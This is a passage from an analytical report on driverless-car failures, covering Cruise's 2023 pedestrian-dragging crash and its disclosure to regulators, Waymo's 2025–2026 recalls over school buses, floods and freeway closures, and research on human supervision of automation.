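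A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side impact, the car was designed to make an "outermost lane stop", in which it pulls over to the edge of the road. The car braked to a halt 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman and set off again about a twentieth of a second later.

The car did not need to move even for this manoeuvre, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its digital map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the car's position as a valid place to stop. The car would probably have stayed still if either the software's estimate of the impact location or the map had been correct.

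Instead, the car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but did not identify or track them. The car stopped because its left rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others. According to Luu's detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the monitoring software registered a failed wheel-speed sensor, when in fact a wheel was spinning on the woman's leg. The car could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. A safeguard against broken parts thus limited her injuries even though no part had broken, because it stopped the car without having to identify the cause.

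### The "minimal risk condition"

The car pulled over to reach a "minimal risk condition". California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, defines this as a low-risk state that a car adopts automatically when its driving system fails or a human does not take over on request. Koopman objects that the name overstates how safe this state is. The industry document that defines the term describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, though other options may carry less risk.

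Stopping in a traffic lane may cause another collision or block an ambulance, but pulling over may injure someone lying beside or beneath the car. To choose between them, the software has to locate everyone nearby, which is especially hard just after a collision, when people may be lying in places the sensors cover badly.

Cruise had a reason to prefer that its cars keep moving, because they had drawn heavy criticism for stopping in the street and obstructing emergency crews, the problem that Koopman and Widen described. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have influenced the design, though he cites no internal document that confirms it. If he is right, Cruise reduced the hazard of blocking emergency crews but introduced the hazard of dragging a pedestrian.

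He recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote staff before it moves again. Cruise employed contractors in Arizona who could see and hear through the car's cameras and microphones, and they connected within five seconds of the impact. By then the car had started to pull over, which it could do without their approval. Waiting would have blocked one lane for a little longer but given the contractors a chance to keep the car where it was.

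How much harm the pull-over manoeuvre added is less clear. Koopman writes that it "undoubtedly" made the woman's injuries much worse, but he cites no medical evidence that separates injuries caused by the dragging from those caused by the two impacts. The DMV wrote more cautiously that the manoeuvre "may have caused" further injury.

### A defect without a failed part

Exponent found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the crash. That finding is reasonable if a fault means a departure from the design. As far as Exponent could tell, the sensors, brakes and computers worked, and the car did what its designers had specified for a side impact, which is how the software had classified the collision.

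Under the broader definition used in this report, there were several faults. The wrong label in the map was a data defect, although Exponent lists it only as a contributing factor. The planning software did not account for collisions between other road users, and this gap in the specification was both a fault and a functional insufficiency. The lidar's poor view of the area close to the car was a performance limit, not necessarily a fault. The triggering condition for this insufficiency was a person low on the ground in front of the car with one leg raised to the side.

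The rule that let the car move without human approval is harder to classify because, like Uber's one-second delay, it was part of a deliberate design, and people recognised it as a mistake only after it had caused harm.

Within a month, Cruise went from finding no fault in the car's response to reporting a defect. Luu reproduces the answers that staff prepared for a meeting with the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, on the morning after the crash. One reads, "We have not identified a fault in AV [autonomous vehicle] response". On 2 November, Cruise filed a defect report with NHTSA and recalled 950 driving systems. It described the defect as a tendency to pull over after some collisions when the car should stay still, for example when a pedestrian is low on the ground in its path. Neither Exponent nor Quinn Emanuel mentions any broken part that Cruise discovered in between. By November, Cruise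 was judging the car by what it ought to do after running someone over, rather than by its design, as staff had in October.

The crash also doesn't fit neatly into a progression that ends with an accident, because the first impact was already an accident and it created a new hazard. The car was stationary with a woman underneath, and its software was about to drive it away. This hazard lasted a twentieth of a second before it began to cause harm, whereas an attentive operator in Tempe would have had seconds to intervene. Nobody was supervising the Cruise car continuously, either from inside or remotely.

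### An "insane hypothetical"

On 3 October, Cruise staff met DMV officials, who asked whether the car should have anticipated the danger. Afterwards Prashanthi Raman, a vice president for government affairs, complained in a message that the officials "tend to ask insane hypotheticals". Alicia Fenrick, the deputy general counsel, agreed, according to Luu's transcript of the exchange. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case".

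These remarks are poor evidence of what Cruise's engineers had foreseen. A lawyer and a government affairs executive exchanged the messages after the crash, while they were defending the company. The best evidence would be Cruise's hazard analysis from before the crash. Neither firm reviewed Cruise's safety processes, and the public reports do not show whether anyone had listed such a collision. We therefore cannot tell whether this was an unknown unknown for the engineers or a possibility they had considered and dismissed.

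The claim that nobody could have responded to the event is easier to test. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided the woman if it had requested braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane. Koopman concludes that it was physically possible for the car to stop. This point is weak on its own, because the software would have had to recognise her and brake with no delay, and it actually took about half a second. Braking somewhat sooner would have softened the impact, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

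The stronger argument concerns earlier warning signs. Koopman lists several, including the woman stopping in a traffic lane, the Nissan hitting her and the Nissan braking hard. Her stop was ambiguous, because people often pause between lanes in a busy city and drivers usually brake for them. A robotaxi that stopped each time would cause problems of its own. The Nissan hitting her a few feet away was much less ambiguous. It happened 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, which left 2.1 seconds to start braking. A robotaxi that needed half a second to react could have stopped in time if its designers had programmed it to brake for a collision in the next lane.

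Exponent nevertheless concludes that the second impact "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the first. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own stopping calculation, though the reason may be in the redacted text.

Its comparison with human drivers has a related weakness. Exponent assumes a driver needs 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop, which totals more than the 2.9 seconds available. But a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance, as in the NTSB's estimate for Tempe. By Exponent's figures, a driver who reacted in 2 seconds would just have avoided the woman, and a slower one would have hit her at a reduced speed or without braking at all. Most people would probably have hit her, as Exponent says, but a computer with a shorter reaction time had a real chance of stopping.

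An unnamed former driverless car executive told Luu it was unsurprising that the car did not react until the woman was in its path, because most or perhaps all such cars lacked human-like "scene understanding". This is one person's opinion, given after the event, but if it is accurate, people in the industry already knew about the general weakness, even if nobody had imagined this particular collision.

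The dragging was more foreseeable than the first impact. Cruise's engineers had planned for collisions with vulnerable people, since the software ranked collisions by likely injury. A person hit by a car can end up underneath it, however they came to be in the road. Engineers did not need to imagine the Nissan's part in the crash to ask whether the car should move before anyone knew where the person was. Exponent accepts that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

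According to Cruise, this was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles of driving. The cars had therefore hardly ever used the rule for what to do after hitting someone, so experience on the road would not have prompted the question.

### Who knew about the dragging

The first people to witness the dragging were contractors, and hours passed before the news reached Cruise's managers.

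| When | Who learned of it | How |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October, 9.29 p.m. | Remote staff in Arizona | Video and sound from the car |
| About 10.17 p.m. | A contractor at the scene | Blood and skin on the road, two to three car lengths from the car |
| 3 October, 3.45 a.m. | A crisis chat channel with 77 members | A message from an engineering director |
| 6.00 a.m. | The crisis management team, in a meeting of over 100 people | Discussion of that message |
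| 6.45 a.m. | Senior leaders, including the chief executive | Discussion in their own meeting |
| After 1.40 p.m. | NHTSA | The full video, which Cruise had uploaded |
| 3.30 p.m. | City police, fire and transport officials | The full video, which they watched several times |
| 6 October | The public | An article in *Forbes* |
| By 16 October | The DMV | Another government agency |

The first entry is based on notes Cruise took when it interviewed the remote staff on 10 and 12 October. One of them had seen the woman flung onto the hood and said, "You could see and hear the bumps." Another had seen the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not check these accounts because one person declined an interview and the other did not reply.

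If the accounts are right, Cruise's remote centre had the information more than six hours before the crisis team did. There is no sign that anyone from the team asked the remote staff what they had seen. The contractor at the scene took more than 100 photographs and videos, but Cruise told him to bring in his phone instead of posting them to the usual chat channel. He believed this was to protect the woman's privacy. The full video from the car was ready at 2.14 a.m., but the system did not notify staff until 6.28 a.m., after processing all the car's other data. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, used the remote centre's data to work out what had happened and posted the 3.45 a.m. message.

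Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence, apart from the contractor's pictures, that any employee knew of the dragging on the night of the crash. Koopman points out that such statements are easy to misread because the remote staff were contractors, not employees.

Meanwhile the crisis team concentrated on the press. Early news stories blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, but Cruise had a video that showed the Nissan's involvement. Its communications staff drafted a statement that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. They didn't know this was false when they wrote it, but they were still giving it to reporters on the afternoon of 3 October, after senior members of the team had learned it was false.

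More than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging by the time the company met its regulators that day. According to notes from a preparatory meeting, Fenrick called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The staff planned to play the full video and answer any questions. Wood played it over a faltering home internet connection, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud to NHTSA or the DMV. DMV officials later said they had not seen the end of the video. Most of the Cruise employees present believed they had played all of it, but one agreed with the DMV. An examination of Wood's computer could not determine which account was correct.

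Other Cruise employees also didn't know about the dragging. The chief legal officer said he was unaware of it when he went into the DMV meeting. Two of the four employees at the meeting with city officials learned of it from the video at the same time as the officials. The paralegal who wrote the crash report that NHTSA requires within a day said nobody had told him either. Before the ten-day report, he asked colleagues for updates and checked the incident database, found nothing new, and submitted the same account again.

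Quinn Emanuel concludes that the evidence does not establish an intent to mislead regulators, and points out that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours. But the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. There is also evidence that some staff noticed the misunderstanding and did not correct it. In the exchange about hypotheticals, one of the two executives wrote that no regulator had "really clued in" that the car had moved after running the woman over. Other employees recalled that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not asked.

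At 12.40 p.m. on 3 October, engineers explained the dragging to senior leaders and asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided against it because of the cars' overall safety record. From then on, the leaders were knowingly operating cars with a hazard they considered too rare to act on, and the cars kept driving for another three weeks.

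### The cost to Cruise

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the car's behaviour after the collision and Cruise's failure to disclose the pull-over. Koopman argues that the poor communication, more than the crash itself, eventually shut down operations. The order only partly supports him, since the DMV also found that cars that respond to a collision this way were unsafe on public roads.

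NHTSA had opened an investigation on 16 October into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, covering this crash and three other incidents. Cruise paused driverless operations in all its markets later that month. The November recall included a software update that, according to Cruise, would have kept the car stationary after the impact. In December the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face sanctions for providing incomplete information and making misleading public statements. Cruise offered to settle for $75,000.

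Vogt resigned, and Cruise cut 24 per cent of its workforce. Eleven employees involved in briefing the regulators left. In late January 2024, when Cruise published the two reports, its driverless cars were still off the road.

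## Waymo's failures around school buses, floods and road closures, 2025–2026

The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco each happened once, so investigators could not use later crashes to check whether they had found every cause. Waymo's robotaxis failed repeatedly, which makes that check possible. In 2025 and 2026 they drove past stopped school buses, into flood water and into closed freeway lanes. Waymo changed its software or restricted where the cars could drive, but similar events happened again. Public reports mention no injuries in any of these events.

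### The overall safety record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the American robotaxi business. Its cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week. By Waymo's own figures, they crash much less often than human drivers. In November 2026 the company claimed 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) also gives Waymo's figure of 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury. Eleven months earlier, the company had claimed 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer with injured pedestrians.

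Outside analyses broadly support the direction of these figures. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) mentions two independent analyses, by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI, that support Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year, but the company had also put more cars on the road.

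Critics look at events that crash figures leave out. Scripps News summarises a June 2026 CNN analysis that found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, such as running red lights or passing within inches of pedestrians. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated incidents and that the overwhelming majority of rides are uneventful. Both claims can be true, and a count of incidents can't show whether robotaxis run red lights more often per mile than human drivers do.

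Waymo's good crash record is compatible with a serious fault in one situation. A car that passes a stopped school bus creates a hazard but usually hits nobody, so most such passes don't affect the crash figures. Even if a few caused crashes, a fault confined to school buses would hardly change an average over all driving.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody in it struck a nine-year-old who was crossing the road in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The child reportedly suffered minor injuries. This collision does count in the figures, and federal investigators are treating it separately from the school-bus cases.

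### A car that tried to get out of the way

When children get on or off an American school bus, the driver switches on flashing red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm, because some children may cross the road. Other drivers must stop and wait until the signals end.

The school districts had the earliest evidence that Waymo's cars did not always stop for school buses. Austin's district in Texas fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to the trade magazine School Transportation News. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reported that the district's videos showed Waymo cars passing its buses 20 times from the first week of classes in August 2025 onwards. Atlanta's public schools counted six such passes between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school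 buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

The public found out in September, when an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of one such pass. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), by the federal road safety agency NHTSA, the car approached the bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children getting off, and along the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of the media coverage. Given how many miles Waymo's cars drive, the agency considered the likelihood of earlier incidents "high".

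Waymo gave its explanation in December, in a filing that NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included features to keep the car from blocking "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how another part of the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

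Uber's software in Tempe also failed because of the way several rules combined. Waymo says the old features caused no such behaviour until the new predictions triggered them. A reviewer who checked only whether the new predictions were more accurate would probably have missed this. As with Cruise, a rule meant to stop cars from obstructing others made them move when they should have stayed still.

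Waymo's monitoring recorded its first known event of this kind on 22 September, the day of the televised pass in Atlanta. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the bus driver had retracted the stop arm. Waymo recognised the significance only later. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such passes and found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and by 17 November all 3,067 affected cars had it.

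Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed the company to ask whether it had done so and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced the recall on 5 December. The company believed its recent fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall did not change the cars, which had received the new software weeks earlier.

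### The remote assistant's "No"

On 12 January 2026, at about 7.55 a.m., a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up children, and a Waymo car with no passengers passed it from the opposite direction. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to reconstruct the incident.

The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises driverless cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth human driver went past. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still extended. The car behind followed, and no one was hit.

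The bus's red lights were flashing and the weather was clear, so the assistant should have answered yes. The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant was wrong. The video may have been poor, the assistant may have looked too briefly, or the assistant may have seen other cars driving past and inferred that the bus was not loading. Each cause would need a different remedy, such as a better video link, more time or better training.

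The car had already stopped, which was the safe response, and a one-word answer from one remote assistant was enough to make it go. If the software had required stronger evidence for leaving than for staying, such as a second assistant's agreement, the mistake would have been less likely to have any effect, but cars would have waited longer behind buses that had already switched off their lights. A Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how driverless-car companies use remote assistants, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet.

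Austin's school district also reported that, two days later, a Waymo car met a school bus on a special-needs route and passed it. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations since the start of the school year, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The NTSB is also investigating an incident on 25 March in which a Waymo car passed a school bus, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

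### What the repair could show

A repair tests the engineers' explanation of a failure. If the symptom disappears after they remove the supposed cause, they have some evidence that they were right. If it returns, they may have misidentified the cause, removed only some of several causes, made an incomplete repair, or introduced a new fault with the same symptom.

Waymo's November release was a poor test even before the cars started passing school buses again, because it contained other changes to how they behaved around the buses. If the passes had stopped completely, nobody outside the company could have told which change had stopped them.

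The available evidence points to several causes. Atlanta's count began in May 2025, more than three months before the release that Waymo blamed. Waymo's engineers were studying "increased rates" of such passes, which implies that some had occurred before the increase. In December the company told NPR only that the software issue had contributed to the incidents. On 12 January the car stopped and then left because of a person's answer, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that it was trying to get out of the bus's way. Waymo may therefore have identified and removed one cause while others remained.

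On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a completed recall solved the problem. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy. The agency's total is confidential, as the blog post Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out from the filing. The public counts cover different places and periods:

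| Who counted | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta's public schools | May to 11 November 2025 | 6 passes |
| Austin's school district | August to 24 November 2025 | 19 passes |
| Waymo, for the cause it had identified | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 traffic citations |
| Austin's school district | August 2025 to mid-January 2026 | 24 passes |
| NHTSA | Not public | Total confidential, most after 17 November 2025 |

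The repair may have had some effect even though most incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the repair, while almost a year passed between the repair and the query. NHTSA was also looking for such incidents by then. To judge the repair, investigators would need to know how often Waymo cars met a stopped bus in each period and how often they failed to wait.

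Austin's school district counted 19 passes in about 14 weeks and then five more in about seven weeks. The second period included Thanksgiving and the winter holidays, so the rate per school week was probably slightly over one in both periods. The numbers are small, and Waymo may have had more cars in the city by January, but there was no sign of the large drop one would expect if the repair had removed the main cause.

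In reply to the recall query, Waymo said it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. Bot Mutiny could not check this claim. A lack of citations is weaker evidence than a lack of passes, because the first event in Waymo's recall report did not lead to a citation. Schools were also closed for much of the summer. Still, every bus in Austin's fleet has a camera, so several months of term without a citation there would be a good sign. It would suggest that Waymo's later changes worked where the first repair had not, though it would not explain the incidents between November and March.

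The cause of those incidents is still undetermined, as is the number that involved a remote assistant. NHTSA's query is a request for answers, not a finding that the repair failed, and the NTSB has not determined a probable cause.

### Whether to keep driving

In September 2025 the effect of the new predictions on the old features was probably an unknown unknown to Waymo's engineers. By January 2026 they faced a known unknown, because they knew that the cars still passed school buses but could not have known all the reasons. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what should make a company stop operating once there is proof that its cars repeatedly break a traffic law. He notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars instead of suspending the service.

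Either measure would have protected children whatever the cause. A suspension during school travel times would have prevented the January pass, even though nobody had predicted that a remote assistant would give the wrong answer. This is a strong argument for the district's request, especially since the request covered only a few hours a day.

But if Waymo's cars do have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, the suspension would have made other accidents more likely by replacing them with human drivers for those hours. Human drivers also pass school buses. Austin's cameras record slightly more than 7,000 illegal passes a year, according to School Transportation News, and five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January had human drivers. Waymo's safety board looked at the rates for human drivers before it decided on the recall.

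The comparison with human drivers would be more useful if it accounted for how many cars Waymo had in Austin and how often they met school buses. It also overlooks that Waymo can keep its whole fleet away from school buses with one instruction, while no authority can immediately stop thousands of careless drivers from passing them. Waymo restricted its fleet much more readily when its cars had trouble with floods and freeways.

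### Flood water in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed and drove in, according to Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), from the news aggregator HeadTopics, places the event in San Antonio, Texas.

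The car's sensors and perception software had already identified the danger, so a novelty detector would have added nothing. The defect was in the response. On faster roads, the software could slow the car for deep water without stopping it. Waymo gives no reason for this. Its designers may have feared that a car stopped on a fast road would be hit from behind, in which case they weighed that risk against the danger of deep water and underestimated the latter.

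The recall covers 3,791 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022, so the defect may have been dormant for up to four years. Its triggering condition was deep water on a fast road, which a car working mostly in dry weather would seldom meet.

Waymo seems to have noticed this problem before any regulator did. On the same day, it used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving when and where there was a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later. The driving restrictions relied on someone predicting where water would collect, rather than on the software responding correctly to it.

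That prediction seems to have been incomplete. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. When Waymo filed its recall report on 6 May, it was still working on a final remedy.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering the public rides on freeways in November 2025. This extended its operational design domain to roads where cars travel faster and crews often close lanes or whole ramps for construction.

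Waymo describes the first failures in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, Arizona, one car drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more did the same on 19 April. The next day, a safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company improved how it identified and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it could find the causes.

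At least one failure in May was obvious to the passengers. Elliot Slade told CBS News that his robotaxi sped up as it passed construction signs and lights, with police in the distance. Police chased the car before it left the freeway.

According to the recall report, in the May events the software gave too much weight to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. These faults need different fixes. If the software does not recognise the cones as a closure, engineers need to improve recognition. That won't help if it recognises the closure but enters it to avoid something else, in which case they need to change how it ranks dangers. The "and/or" leaves unclear how many cars had each fault and whether some had both.

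Waymo improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, gave those zones a higher priority, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. It also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote assistants do more if a car entered one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Public freeway rides returned from 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

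On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The officers were conducting a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow all the traffic behind them. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo car to slow it down.

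California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. A spokesman called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The department said the November events came after Waymo had taken corrective action. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has solved the problems. Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets but continued tests with trained staff behind the wheel.

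The second repair therefore failed in much the same way as the first, but there is even less public evidence about why. Neither Waymo nor the department has published a cause for the November events. The traffic break may be a different kind of failure from the others, since it involved moving police cars and no cones or closure signs.

Waymo's cars sometimes failed in groups, a pattern that the school-bus counts do not show. Five cars failed on one day in Phoenix, seven on one day in the Bay Area, and three at the same closure in November. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next will probably read it correctly, but Waymo's cars run the same software, so a layout that misleads one is likely to mislead the next. If someone at the company notices the first mistake in time, they can prevent more failures by closing that stretch of road to the fleet.

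Waymo calls the closure zones in Phoenix "pre-planned", so the road crews knew the place and time beforehand. In Aven's terms, the location of each closure was known to others even if the car's software missed it. Giving the company this information is a partial remedy that does not require better software. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes new rules that do this for emergencies. Local officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must not enter, and any car already inside must leave.

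### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025 a fire cut the power to traffic lights in parts of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled at the dark junctions. They blocked streets and held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, according to HeadTopics. Waymo shut down its service, and staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. These details may be unreliable, because the same article misreports the question that the remote assistant answered in January. CBS News confirms only that cars shut down during the power cut. Anyone on the street could see the stalled cars, but neither account identifies who first reported them.

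A single dark traffic light is a minor problem for a driverless car, which can treat the junction as an all-way stop or request help from a remote assistant. During a power cut, hundreds of cars may reach dark lights within minutes. If they all request help, the assistants may not be able to keep up.

This can happen quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company has 300 cars in a city and 20 remote assistants, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day each car asks for help once every ten minutes, which makes 30 requests a minute, and cars don't wait long. Then the traffic lights go out, and each car needs help at a dark junction after every two minutes of driving. The assistants can still answer only 40 requests a minute, so about 80 cars can be moving at any time. The other 220 stand at junctions,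 and each waits about five and a half minutes for an answer.

The company in this example planned for an average number of requests and assumed that cars would need help at different times. The problem arises even though no assistant makes a mistake and no car has a broken part. Testing one car at one dark junction would not reveal it, because that car would get its answer in 30 seconds.

HeadTopics describes the stalled cars in San Francisco but does not mention requests for remote help, so its account cannot establish that a queue contributed. The cars might also have stopped because the software could not handle dark signals, or because Waymo ordered them to stop. Records of when each car requested help and when it received an answer would distinguish between these explanations. More staff or fewer requests would have helped if most cars stalled while waiting for an answer, but not if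 they stalled without requesting help or after receiving a correct answer.

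## Experiments on people who supervise automation

Uber relied on an operator in Tempe to catch what its software missed, and Waymo relied on a remote assistant to tell its car whether a school bus was loading, but neither person prevented the failure. Psychologists were studying such jobs decades before driverless cars existed, and their results suggest that even careful, experienced people do them badly.

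### The ironies of automation

The classic explanation comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about industrial plants that people run from a control room, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge, a psychologist, argued that designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much of the work as they can, and the operator is left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. That includes the hardest job in the plant, noticing that the automatic system has gone wrong and taking over from it.

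Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Her knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people build such knowledge by acting and seeing the result, and they recall best what they use often. She also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for this, but an operator responding to an urgent alarm doesn't have that time.

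Operators usually take over because something is wrong, so they need more skill than average and fewer other demands on them. But they have had less practice because of automation, and the emergency adds to their workload. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

Even good training is limited, because simulators cannot reproduce a fault that nobody knows about and written procedures cover only the failures that somebody foresaw. Companies therefore teach operators to follow instructions but rely on them to improvise when the instructions don't cover a fault. Operators may be the last safeguard against an unknown unknown, but they cannot rehearse that part of the job. Bainbridge recommends teaching them general strategies, using rare events known to the trainer but not the trainee.

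She built this argument on other people's studies, some of them preliminary, and did not test it as a whole. A recent study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues supports the step about lost practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes the study. It followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it in the three months after.

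The comparison covered 1,443 examinations, but the researchers did not assign patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to acquire. The doctors may have kept the skill but searched less hard because they had become used to a machine's help. If so, it is less clear that more practice would help than if they had lost the skill.

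### Lapses of attention and the rarity of failures

Watching is difficult even for someone who has kept her skills. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's experiments on vigilance, published in 1950, as evidence that nobody, however motivated, can effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She concludes that an automatic alarm has to do the watching, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

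The more reliable a system is, the fewer errors its supervisor sees. Suppose the robots in the invented warehouse ask the supervisor to confirm that an aisle is clear before they enter it. She answers 100 requests a shift, and the robots are right 99.9 per cent of the time. She is careful, catching 90 per cent of the wrong outputs and rejecting only 1 per cent of the right ones. The second column of figures shows what happens if engineers make the robots ten times more reliable.

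| | Robots right 99.9 per cent of the time | Robots right 99.99 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between wrong outputs | 10 shifts | 100 shifts |
| Chance that a shift contains none | 90 per cent | 99 per cent |
| Chance that a new supervisor meets none in her first 20 shifts | 14 per cent | 82 per cent |
| Robots she stops needlessly for each wrong output she catches | 11 | 111 |

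With the less reliable robots, eleven of every twelve rejections are unnecessary. If the supervisor approved every request without looking, she would be right 99.9 per cent of the time, and checking them carefully lowers that to 99.0 per cent. Checking is still worthwhile if hitting a worker is much worse than eleven delays, but she sees the delays far more often than the benefit. She also has little chance to learn what a wrong output looks like, because she sees only about 22 in a year of 220 shifts and hears about the ones she approved only if somebody notices the consequences.

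If the supervisor pays less attention as the robots improve, uncaught errors can remain as frequent as before. If the robots get one request in 1,000 wrong and she misses a tenth of those errors, there is one uncaught error in every 10,000 requests. The rate is the same if the robots improve to one error in 10,000 requests but she stops checking.

Her attention might not slip that far, but there are reasons to expect some decline. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Dr Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology, points out that people searching medical images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. He puts the prevalence of disease in North American breast screening at about 0.4 per cent, which is four times the rate of wrong outputs in the first column. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025),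 David Bates of Harvard University worried that people will oversee AI less closely as it becomes more accurate.

Bainbridge thinks that inserting artificial failures to keep supervisors alert would be a mistake, because the supervisors would stop trusting the system.

### Trust in a system that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions and disregard evidence against them. It differs from a lapse of attention because a person can look straight at the evidence and still accept a wrong output.

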